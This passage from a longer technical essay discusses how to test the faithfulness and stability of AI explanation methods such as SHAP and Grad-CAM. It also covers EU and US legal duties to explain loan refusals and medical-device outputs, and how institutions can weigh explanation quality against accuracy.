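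The value of a stability test depends on how realistic its changes are. Ralinirina and colleagues added random noise to every feature, but they acknowledge that a drought is not a random disturbance of rainfall. For a lender, realistic changes would include a slightly different income, a rounded figure or a new random seed.

None of these tests involves the people who will read the explanations. Only a trial with intended users can show that explanations improve decisions, and the pooled results so far give little reason to assume that they do. Even a successful trial can't show that an explanation describes the model accurately, because an inaccurate one can still improve decisions on average by making people trust a good model.

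### Why the scores disagree

In the earlier example with two interchangeable triggers, an explanation might name only one of them. Removing that trigger does not change the prediction, so the explanation gets the worst possible score for comprehensiveness. Keeping only that trigger preserves the prediction, so the explanation gets the best possible score for sufficiency. Both scores are correct, and both are called faithfulness.

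Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, measured how common such conflicts are. Their benchmark, LATEC, applied 20 metrics to 17 methods on photographs, three-dimensional scans and other three-dimensional shapes, using 326,790 saliency maps. On photographs, a method based on a network's attention weights ranked first of the 17 on three faithfulness metrics and last on a fourth, so someone who reported only one of these metrics could have presented it as either the best method or the worst.

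The team then checked whether the metrics agreed about each method more than random rankings would. For four of the methods, the metrics did in only about 27% of cases. The metrics mostly agreed about Kernel SHAP, and on photographs most of the faithfulness metrics ranked it near the bottom.

Agreement between metrics doesn't prove that they are right either. LATEC's three metrics for how simple a map is agreed almost completely in rating Grad-CAM's smooth patches as more complex than maps of scattered pixels. Klein and colleagues find this hard to believe, and suspect the metrics are wrong because they treat every pixel separately.

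LATEC can help someone choose between methods, and Klein and colleagues suggest starting with Expected Gradients. But LATEC only ranks the methods. Its raw scores have no fixed meaning, so the best of 17 methods might still be too unfaithful for a hospital to use.

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, tested the metrics themselves. Their tool, MetaQuantus, disturbs the image or the network's weights in two ways. Slight noise leaves the predicted class the same, and a good metric should then give similar scores and rank the methods in the same order. Severe noise changes the predicted class, and a good metric should react. The tool combines four measures of this into a mark from 0 to 1. These are some of the results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs:

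| Metric | Overall mark | Ranks unchanged after slight noise in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Flipping (a removal test) | 0.698 | 71% |
| Weight randomisation | 0.697 | 97% |
| Faithfulness Correlation (a removal test) | 0.480 | 34% |

The ImageNet test ranked only three explanation methods, so a random reshuffle would leave a third of the ranks unchanged on average. Faithfulness Correlation left about the same share unchanged, so a developer who used it to choose a method would have done about as well by picking one at random.

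No metric got full marks, partly because of how the marks are calculated. One of the four measures is the average p-value from a test of whether slight noise shifted the scores. If the noise has no systematic effect, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average about 0.5, so even an ideal metric would probably get about 0.88 overall.

MetaQuantus tests whether a metric is dependable, but not whether it measures the right thing. Hedström and colleagues argue that nobody can check whether a metric measures the right thing without knowing the correct explanation. The weight randomisation metric, for example, received one of the best scores from MetaQuantus, even though maps of pure noise do well on that metric.

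### The FDA researchers' framework

Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, arrange several of these tests into a sequence for medical devices. All four researchers work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates such devices. They would have each explanation method come with a card that states its intended users, task and known failures, along with results on four criteria:

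1. Consistency, their word for stability.
2. Plausibility.
3. Fidelity, or faithfulness.
4. Usefulness, which requires a study with medical professionals.

The order saves money, because a method that fails one of the first three never reaches the expensive study.

The researchers tried the first three criteria on software that finds lesions in mammograms. They used 150 synthetic images, half of which contained a lesion, so they knew exactly where each lesion was. They compared two methods related to Grad-CAM. Ablation CAM switches off parts of the network to measure what each contributes, while Eigen CAM extracts the main pattern in the network's feature maps.

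To test consistency, the researchers lowered the simulated X-ray dose and rotated the images. The heat maps changed noticeably even though the software's accuracy stayed stable. The dose test is more convincing than the rotation test, because one example was rotated by 50 degrees, which is more than a patient is likely to move. On plausibility, Ablation CAM's maps matched the lesions much better than Eigen CAM's. To test fidelity, the researchers randomised layers of the network and masked the most highlighted area. Ablation CAM again did better, because its maps changed and the software's accuracy fell with them. Masking the area that Eigen CAM highlighted hardly reduced accuracy, so the software can't have depended on that area much. The researchers did not test usefulness.

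Testing plausibility before fidelity makes sense for a radiologist, who has no use for a map that points to the wrong place. For a developer, fidelity should come first. LIME's explanation of the wolf classifier highlighted snow, which was implausible but faithful, and a method that regularly produced such explanations would be rejected before anyone measured its fidelity. Lago and colleagues recognise that an explanation can be implausible and faithful, and they wrote the framework for clinicians rather than developers.

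The framework sets no thresholds for reliability. Lago and colleagues say these have to be defined and justified separately for each application. A manufacturer could therefore fill in the whole card without showing whether the method is good enough.

### An acceptance test for lending reasons

Suppose a bank wants to use SHAP to identify the main reason it gives in each refusal letter. The applicant will use that reason to check the bank's facts, contest the decision or decide what to change. Here is one way to set a pass mark for that purpose.

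1. Define a failure. The method fails for an applicant if the main reason changes when nothing relevant has changed. The bank explains her application once as it would for the letter, then again with new random draws and £10 more income.
2. Set a tolerance. The bank decides that at most 1 in 100 refused applicants may get a reason that fails in this way. If it refuses 20,000 people a year, that is up to 200 letters, and it should be prepared to defend that number.
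3. Draw 300 refused applicants at random from recent applications.
4. Run both explanations for each of them and count the failures.
5. Accept the method only if there are none.

A failure counts even if the model, not the interpretability method, caused it, because the applicant gets an arbitrary reason either way. The bank can work out the cause afterwards.

The number 300 comes from a short calculation. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

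$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For $n=300$ this is 0.99%, just inside the tolerance. At ten seconds per explanation, the whole test would take 100 minutes.

The 300 tests are independent only if the bank draws a new background sample for each applicant. If it used one new sample for all 300, a single lucky draw could make the method look stable for everybody. Running 30 applicants ten times each would not give 300 independent tests either, because most of the failures may come from a few people whose top two reasons are nearly tied.

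The test is strict, as the chance of passing shows:

| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 300 cases |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 3% | 0.01% |

A method with a 0.5% failure rate is well within the tolerance but would usually fail the test. The bank can make the test fairer by using a larger sample. With 628 applicants, it can allow two failures and keep the same guarantee, and the same method would then pass 39% of the time. The bank has to choose the sample size and the number of allowed failures beforehand, because if it keeps drawing new samples until one passes, a method with a 1% failure rate has about an even chance of passing within 14 attempts.

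Kernel SHAP with a random background of 100 people would almost certainly fail. Based on Hwang and colleagues' experiments, two runs would give different main reasons at least 3% of the time even on German Credit, where the main reason was fairly stable. On Give Me Some Credit, the bank could expect a failure within the first three applicants. The bank could try more samples, or print both reasons when their scores are too close to separate. If it prints both, it would need to limit the number of reasons per letter, because a letter that listed every reason would never fail.

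A program that gives everyone the same reasons would pass a stability check, so the bank should add a second check. For each applicant, it replaces the named factor with values from approved applicants and runs the model again. If her predicted risk doesn't fall by a margin set in advance, the factor named in the letter didn't count much against her. The same 1% limit covers both checks if the bank counts an applicant as a failure when either one fails. Like every removal test, the second check will wrongly reject a true reason when another problem would have been enough for the refusal on its own. The bank should review those cases by hand and may want to name both problems in the letter.

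#### Subgroups, updates and use

A method can do well overall and still work badly for one group. If 30 of the 300 applicants are under 25, finding no failures among them shows only that the failure rate for young applicants is below about 9.5%. To show that the rate is below 1% in each group, the bank has to sample about 300 people from each. If it tests five groups and wants 95% confidence in all five results together, it needs 459 from each.

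The result also applies only to the system the bank tested. If the bank changes the model, the background sample or the version of the SHAP software, it needs to repeat the test with new applicants. Between updates, it could rerun the check on 25 refusals a week. If the failure rate rose to 5%, the bank would have a 72% chance of seeing at least one failure in the first week and a 92% chance within two weeks.

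The bank should count separately how many applicants would get a different main reason after the model is retrained. It shouldn't treat every such change as a failure, because some changes can be justified.

#### What a pass would leave open

The test covers only the changes someone chose to include. If the explanation flips when an applicant's job title is spelled differently, 300 clean results from adding £10 to income won't reveal it. The results also come from recent applicants, and a recession could bring in people unlike any of them.

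Passing the test also doesn't mean that the reason will help the applicant who receives it. Suppose her refusal letter names debt, and every rerun gives the same reason. Replacing her debt with an approved applicant's lowers her predicted risk by 6 percentage points, which is enough to meet the bank's margin. If she was 10 points above the cut-off, she could pay off her debt, apply again and still be refused.

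## How to weigh explanation quality against accuracy

A bank may find that its most accurate model is also the one whose explanations fail the acceptance test. Before it decides how much accuracy to give up for better explanations, it needs to know what the law leaves open, because some rules require a reason whatever that costs in accuracy. In December 2026 the main rules in the EU and the US stand as follows:

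| Rule | Who can claim an explanation | Must it match the model? | Must it be stable? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation using the system, in some cases | Not stated | Not stated | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | Not stated | Not stated | No practical effect before December 2027 |
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 15 | A person subject to an automated decision | Yes | Not stated | In force |
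| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A refused credit applicant | Yes | Not stated | In force |
| US rules on medical devices | Nobody, as a general rule | No rule | No rule | In force |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places its strictest requirements on systems it classifies as high-risk. According to the National Law Review, credit assessment is in this category because Annex III of the Act lists it as a stand-alone use, while medical devices are included through product safety law.

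The European Commission's *Article 13* covers what the supplier of such a system owes the organisation that uses it. Users must be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A supplier could therefore comply with a system that gives only a score, as long as users know how to read it. The instructions must also report the accuracy and robustness of the system's performance, but the article sets no standard for its explanations.

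The European Commission's *Article 86* is closer to what Alice needs, because it gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the uses in Annex III, but only for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. An explanation that named the wrong factors would hardly be meaningful, but the article doesn't mention faithfulness or stability. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), wants explanations that let people effectively challenge a decision, which would be hard if the reasons changed on a second run.

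Neither Article 13 nor Article 86 has any practical effect yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 13, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. It did not change the date of Article 86. But officials explained in the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation on the draft regulation, that Article 86 has no practical effect until the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply.

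Two further provisions could delay or narrow these duties. A system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, so a bank that introduces a credit model in mid-2027 might not have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86 for years. For medical devices, the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists an August 2027 deadline for the Commission to specify where existing product law allows it to limit the Act's requirements, including those in Article 13.

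### A refused phone contract

European data protection law already gives some people a right to an explanation. In a case that reached the CJEU, the EU's highest court, a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. The agency told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good, but the actual assessment had treated her as unable to afford the contract.

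Her problem was different from Alice's. Nobody suggested that her explanation varied between runs, but it seemed to contradict the decision.

In February 2025 the court ruled that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that a complicated formula or an account of every step would not be enough. According to Lexxion, the court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. A regulator could check this kind of counterfactual explanation by running the model.

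The court set no test of stability, but a bank that gave Alice two different lists of reasons would find it hard to argue that both described the principles it had actually applied. The ruling covers only automated decisions, so a bank whose staff genuinely decide each case may fall outside it. However, under a 2023 ruling by the same court, an agency's score counts as an automated decision if the lender draws heavily on it.

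### Reasons for refused credit in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons, or to tell them they can request those reasons. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act, says the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. These requirements apply even when a model is hard to explain. The commentary also suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

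The commentary does allow different ways of picking the reasons. With a points system, a lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor either with the average of all applicants or with the average of those who only just passed. These invented figures show how the choice can matter:

| Factor | This applicant | All applicants | Applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 20 | 32 | 25 |
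| Income | 15 | 24 | 23 |

The main reason the applicant fell short depends on whom she is compared with, and either answer is accurate and lawful. She falls 12 points short on debt and 9 on income compared with all applicants, so debt is the main reason, but she falls 5 short on debt and 8 on income compared with those who just passed, which makes income the main reason.

The lender makes the same kind of choice when it picks a background sample for SHAP. But it can fix the comparison group for a points system permanently, whereas using a new random sample for Kernel SHAP may in effect change the group with every letter. Under the commentary, other methods are acceptable if their results are substantially similar to those of the two comparisons. This is an indirect argument for stability, since a list that keeps changing can't always resemble a fixed one. But the commentary was written for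 points systems, and a neural network has no points to compare.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no general rule that a device must explain its output. Babic and colleagues point out that, by 2021, a substantial proportion of the AI devices it had allowed onto the market were black boxes. The FDA's nonbinding guidance recommends giving users information such as a device's data, performance and limits. The four-part framework by FDA researchers for testing explanations is a research proposal.

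US law does offer an incentive. Since 2016, some software that advises doctors has been exempt from regulation as a medical device if the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images or signals such as heart recordings, so most systems that come with heat maps don't qualify. A doctor who can review the basis for a recommendation also doesn't necessarily have a faithful account of the model's calculation, because they might see the evidence without learning how much weight the software gave each part of it.

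### What bank supervisors might accept

Bank supervisors mostly regulate how banks manage the risks of their models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidelines from five countries and found that few mention explainability, though many imply it, for instance by expecting senior managers to understand the models they approve. The strictest rule they describe, from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, requires banks to treat a purchased model as unfit for use if they don't fully understand it.

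They say explanation methods can be inaccurate and unstable, and that there is no agreed way to check whether an explanation is correct. They still think regulators may need to allow complex models that perform better but are harder to explain, if banks assess the risks properly and add safeguards. When a model determines how much capital a bank must hold against losses, supervisors could restrict it to certain kinds of risk, or set a minimum capital requirement that applies regardless of the model's results.

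A floor limits the damage when nobody understands why a model has underestimated a risk. It wouldn't help an applicant who is refused a loan, because the refusal itself is the harm. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite guidance for insurers that suits lending better than a floor does. In it, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors suggests considering a simpler model where the risks are high or the explanation tools have their own limitations.

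### A method of choice

An institution choosing between models can work through three steps:

1. Rule out every option that breaks a duty. If the law requires accurate reasons, a model whose explanations fail the test for that purpose is out, however accurate its predictions.
2. If the remaining models are about equally accurate, take the one with the better-tested explanations. A readable model has an advantage here, because its reasons are part of its calculation.
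3. If they differ in accuracy, compare the errors that remain after people have reviewed the outputs.

"About equally accurate" needs a limit, which the institution should set before it sees any results. Suppose a bank decides that a gap of less than 1 percentage point doesn't matter and tests two models on the same 2,000 cases. In 60 cases only the first model is right, in 50 only the second is, and in the rest they are both right or both wrong. The first is ahead by half a point, with a 95% confidence interval of about

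$$\frac{(60-50)\pm1.96\sqrt{60+50}}{2000}=-0.5\%\text{ to }1.5\%$$

The difference could be due to chance, but a gap of more than 1 point is still possible, so the bank hasn't shown that the models are about equal. With 10,000 cases and the same proportions, the interval would run from 0.04 to 0.96 points. The first model would then be demonstrably better, but by less than 1 point, so the two would still count as about equal.

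### Errors after human review

The third step needs a calculation. Let $e$ be the model's error rate, $c$ the share of its errors that reviewers catch and correct, and $w$ the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly overturn. The number of errors left in 1,000 cases is

$$1000\,\bigl[e(1-c)+(1-e)w\bigr]$$

Suppose model A is 95% accurate and its outputs stand without review. Model B is only 93% accurate, but its explanations let reviewers catch 40% of its errors:

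| Option | Model errors left | Correct outputs overturned | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, no review | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| B, reviewers overturn 1% of correct outputs | 42 | 9.3 | 51.3 |
| B, reviewers overturn 0.5% of correct outputs | 42 | 4.7 | 46.7 |

The two options break even when reviewers wrongly overturn 8 of 930 outputs, or 0.86%. A difference of half a percentage point in that rate is enough to change which option is better. The institution can't tell from either model's accuracy score whether reviewers will stay below the break-even rate, so it has to run a trial with its own staff.

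The trial needs to be large. To estimate a rate of about 0.75% to within 0.25 percentage points, the institution would need about 4,600 decisions about correct outputs, which would take at least 92 reviewers if each saw 50 of them. The trial for the pneumonia software needed far fewer decisions per group because it looked for a change of 10 percentage points in how often doctors rejected wrong predictions. If an institution can't run the larger trial, it should admit that it doesn't know which option leaves fewer errors and choose based on duties and costs.

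The assumption that people overturn only 1% of correct outputs may also be optimistic. In the *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* experiment, people with explanations caught nearly as many errors as assumed here, but they also rejected about a quarter of the correct advice. At those rates, model B would have about 280 errors left. Trained staff in a bank or hospital should do better, but it isn't safe to assume they would do 25 times better, as the 1% figure requires.

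An institution can make a low rate easier to reach by sending reviewers only the doubtful cases. Say that 150 of the 1,000 outputs are doubtful, and that these contain 45 of model B's 70 errors. Reviewers who catch 60% of those errors and wrongly overturn 5% of the 105 correct outputs leave

$$70-27+5.25\approx48$$

errors. They may be wrong about 1 in 20 of the correct outputs they see, because they never see the other 825.

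#### A fairer comparison

The comparison so far favours model B because only B has reviewers. If people also reviewed model A without explanations, caught 20% of its errors and overturned 0.5% of its correct outputs, 44.8 errors would remain, fewer than in either result for B. A fair trial therefore needs one group that reviews model A and another that reviews model B without explanations. Without the second group, an institution may credit the explanations with catching errors that reviewers would have caught anyway.

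Review also takes time. At two minutes a case, reviewing 1,000 outputs takes 33 hours. At best, model B with review leaves 3.3 fewer errors than model A without it, so avoiding each error takes about ten hours of work. A hospital might gladly spend that time to avoid missing a cancer, but a shop that uses a model to recommend products would not.

### When some errors cost more

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. Suppose the two models look for a heart condition that 100 of 1,000 patients have, and that model B's reviewers catch 40% of both kinds of error and overturn 0.5% of correct outputs:

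| Option | Missed cases | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, no review | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| B, reviewed | 12.4 | 34.3 | 46.7 |

Model B makes fewer errors than model A but misses more cases. If a missed case is $k$ times as bad as a false alarm, the total harm is $10k+40$ for A and $12.4k+34.3$ for B. These are equal when $k$ is about 2.4. A hospital that considers a missed case ten times as bad should choose A, because its total harm is 140, compared with about 158 for B.

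The person who sets $k$ often doesn't bear both kinds of loss. A bank loses money when it wrongly approves a loan, but most of the harm from a wrong refusal falls on the applicant. A bank that counted only its own losses would set the weights very differently than the applicant would.

### The argument for a less accurate model

Hatherley and colleagues would sometimes accept lower accuracy, mainly because doctors may reject a system they find opaque. People may also reject an algorithm's advice after seeing it make even small mistakes, a reaction known as algorithm aversion. Hatherley and colleagues think designers have reason to respect doctors' preference for readable systems when it is widespread, even if it is a prejudice.

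They also question how much accuracy matters for some tasks. In an earlier study they cite, some pathologists saw an AI system's job as pointing out suspicious areas of a slide for them to judge. One said that for this purpose "it doesn't have to be very accurate". That is reasonable for false alarms, which a pathologist can dismiss, but riskier for suspicious areas the system misses, because the pathologist may look at them less carefully.

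A small calculation shows how strong the argument from aversion is. Suppose doctors make 80 errors per 1,000 cases on their own, a black box makes 50 and a readable model makes 70. If doctors follow a model in some share of cases and otherwise rely on their own judgment, the number of errors avoided is

$$\text{share followed}\times(80-\text{model's errors})$$

If doctors always follow the model they are given, the black box avoids 30 errors and the readable model avoids 10. If they always followed the readable model but followed the black box in less than a third of cases, the readable model would do more good. If the readable model avoided 20 errors, that threshold would rise to two-thirds, which is easier to imagine.

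The argument is therefore convincing when the gap in accuracy is small or distrust is severe. The calculation assumes that doctors ignore advice at random. Partial use of the black box is better than the calculation suggests if they mostly reject wrong advice, and worse if they mostly reject advice that is right but surprising. Distrust can also fade, as it may have done in the Swedish breast-screening trial, so a hospital that chooses the less accurate model because of distrust should check again after a year or two.

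Hatherley and colleagues conclude that in many cases nobody can tell in advance which kind of system will help patients more. Their reasoning also offers little support for post hoc explanations, which they consider incomplete and often aimed at no particular audience. They distinguish an explanation of how a model reached a judgment from a justification of why the judgment is good. A doctor who disagrees with a model wants the justification, which a highlighted area on a scan doesn't provide.

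### Arrhythmia, dialysis and a loan

Babic and colleagues think that their imagined system for allotting dialysis machines should be readable. They would accept a black box for the task performed by RhythmAnalytics, a neural network that detects more than 15 kinds of irregular heartbeat (arrhythmia) from heart recordings. The three steps give broadly the same answers, with one complication.

For arrhythmia, no duty in the table rules out a black box. If the black box is clearly more accurate, the choice depends on the errors that remain after a cardiologist reviews its output. She can check the output by reading the recording herself, without knowing how the network reached it. The hospital should weight missed cases heavily and run a trial to see whether marking the suspicious heartbeats helps her. It should add an explanation of how the network reached its output only if the same trial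 shows that the explanation helps too.

Error counts alone don't capture the difficulty of allocating dialysis machines, because each error denies a machine to a patient who needed it more. Suppose that with a black box, 4 of every 100 machines go to someone with less need than a patient who was turned away, and that with a readable model, 6 do. Choosing the readable model would then deny two more patients per 100 machines the treatment they should have had. Those patients could reasonably object that being able to read the rule doesn't justify losing their treatment. Babic and colleagues accept such losses for the sake of procedural fairness, but they don't say how large the losses may be. Whoever is publicly accountable for the service should make that decision, knowing how many patients it would affect.

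The hospital may be able to get most of the fairness more easily by letting a black box estimate the kidney damage and using a short published rule to turn the estimate into a place in the queue. A patient could see how the hospital ranked everyone and could challenge her estimate by asking for another test. She still couldn't see how the model reached the estimate, so this works only if doctors have an independent way to measure the damage.

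The law requires accurate reasons for a loan refusal in the US and, if the decision is automated, in the EU. A bank therefore can't use a black box that has no explanations or one whose SHAP explanations keep changing. It can use a readable model, or a black box with an explanation method that has passed its test.

The third step doesn't work well in lending, because the bank never learns which refused applicants would have repaid. It can still estimate what the difference between the models costs among the applicants it approves. Suppose that each model would approve 800 of 1,000 applicants, and that 4.0% of the black box's borrowers would default against 4.2% of the readable model's. The readable model would lead to 1.6 more defaults, which at £5,000 each would cost £8,000, or £8 per application. The bank can compare this with the cost of testing the black box's explanations, retesting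 them after every update and handling complaints about wrong reasons. With a gap that small, the readable model is probably the better choice. If the gap were ten times larger, the bank would have good reason to pay for the tests.

### What the public prefers

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people. Participants valued interpretable AI in general, and considered interpretability more important when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. But when they had to trade it against accuracy, they prioritized accuracy, most strongly in those same situations. Dialysis involves both high stakes and scarce resources, so these participants would probably have disagreed with Babic and colleagues.

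Two British citizens' juries reached similar conclusions about medicine after meeting for five days. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues convened the juries, of 18 people each, for *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021). The jurors chose between AI systems that differed in accuracy and explainability. They preferred accuracy in the two health care scenarios, one of which was about matching kidneys to transplant patients. In the recruitment and criminal justice scenarios, they valued explainability at least as much as accuracy. One reason was that people who know why they lost out can do better next time, which is also why a refused borrower wants an explanation.

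Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that the juries seem to support Alex John London's view that patients care more about whether something works than whether their doctor knows how. But the jurors assumed that the stated accuracy was correct and the explanations were true. A real patient has only a test score, which may depend on a shortcut. So we can't tell from the jurors' answers how much accuracy people would give up for a post hoc explanation that may be wrong, though presumably it would be less.

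Majority preference also can't determine what an institution owes an individual. Even if most people would accept unexplained loan refusals in return for slightly cheaper credit, a refused applicant would still have a legal right to know why she was refused.

### When to show no explanation

An institution should not give an explanation that fails its test to someone who would rely on it. If the law requires a reason, the institution has to change the method or the model. Otherwise, leaving the explanation out is often the best choice.

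This applies most clearly when a trial finds that explanations make people accept more advice without rejecting more of the wrong advice. Babic and colleagues warn that post hoc reasons can create "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works. People also tend to fit the reasons they get into a story that makes sense to them. A doctor who sees "age" and "blood pressure" beside a prediction can easily think of a mechanism that links them, and may then be more confident than she was with the prediction alone.

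An explanation is also best left out when its reader can't use it. A nurse who has seconds to respond to an alarm can't weigh six feature scores. She needs to know how often the alarm is right for similar patients, which the hospital can measure from its own records. A list of scores may not help after something has gone wrong either. Babic and colleagues point out that modern systems often contain several black boxes, so investigators would have to combine a partial explanation of each to find the mistake.

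They suggest instead letting users explore a model by asking for its output with different inputs or additional data. When a baby may be born too early to survive, doctors and expectant parents already use decision aids this way to see how the uncertainties affect the risks and benefits of resuscitation. Users see the model's own outputs, so they don't have to rely on a second method's approximation. But as with the curves of a GAM, the model's response to a changed input doesn't show what would happen if the patient actually changed.

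If a hospital withholds explanations from doctors and nurses, developers can still use them to look for faults and auditors can still ask for them, provided that each use has passed its own test. The hospital should also tell its staff that it has left the explanations out and why. Otherwise, someone may switch them back on, believing that more information can only help.
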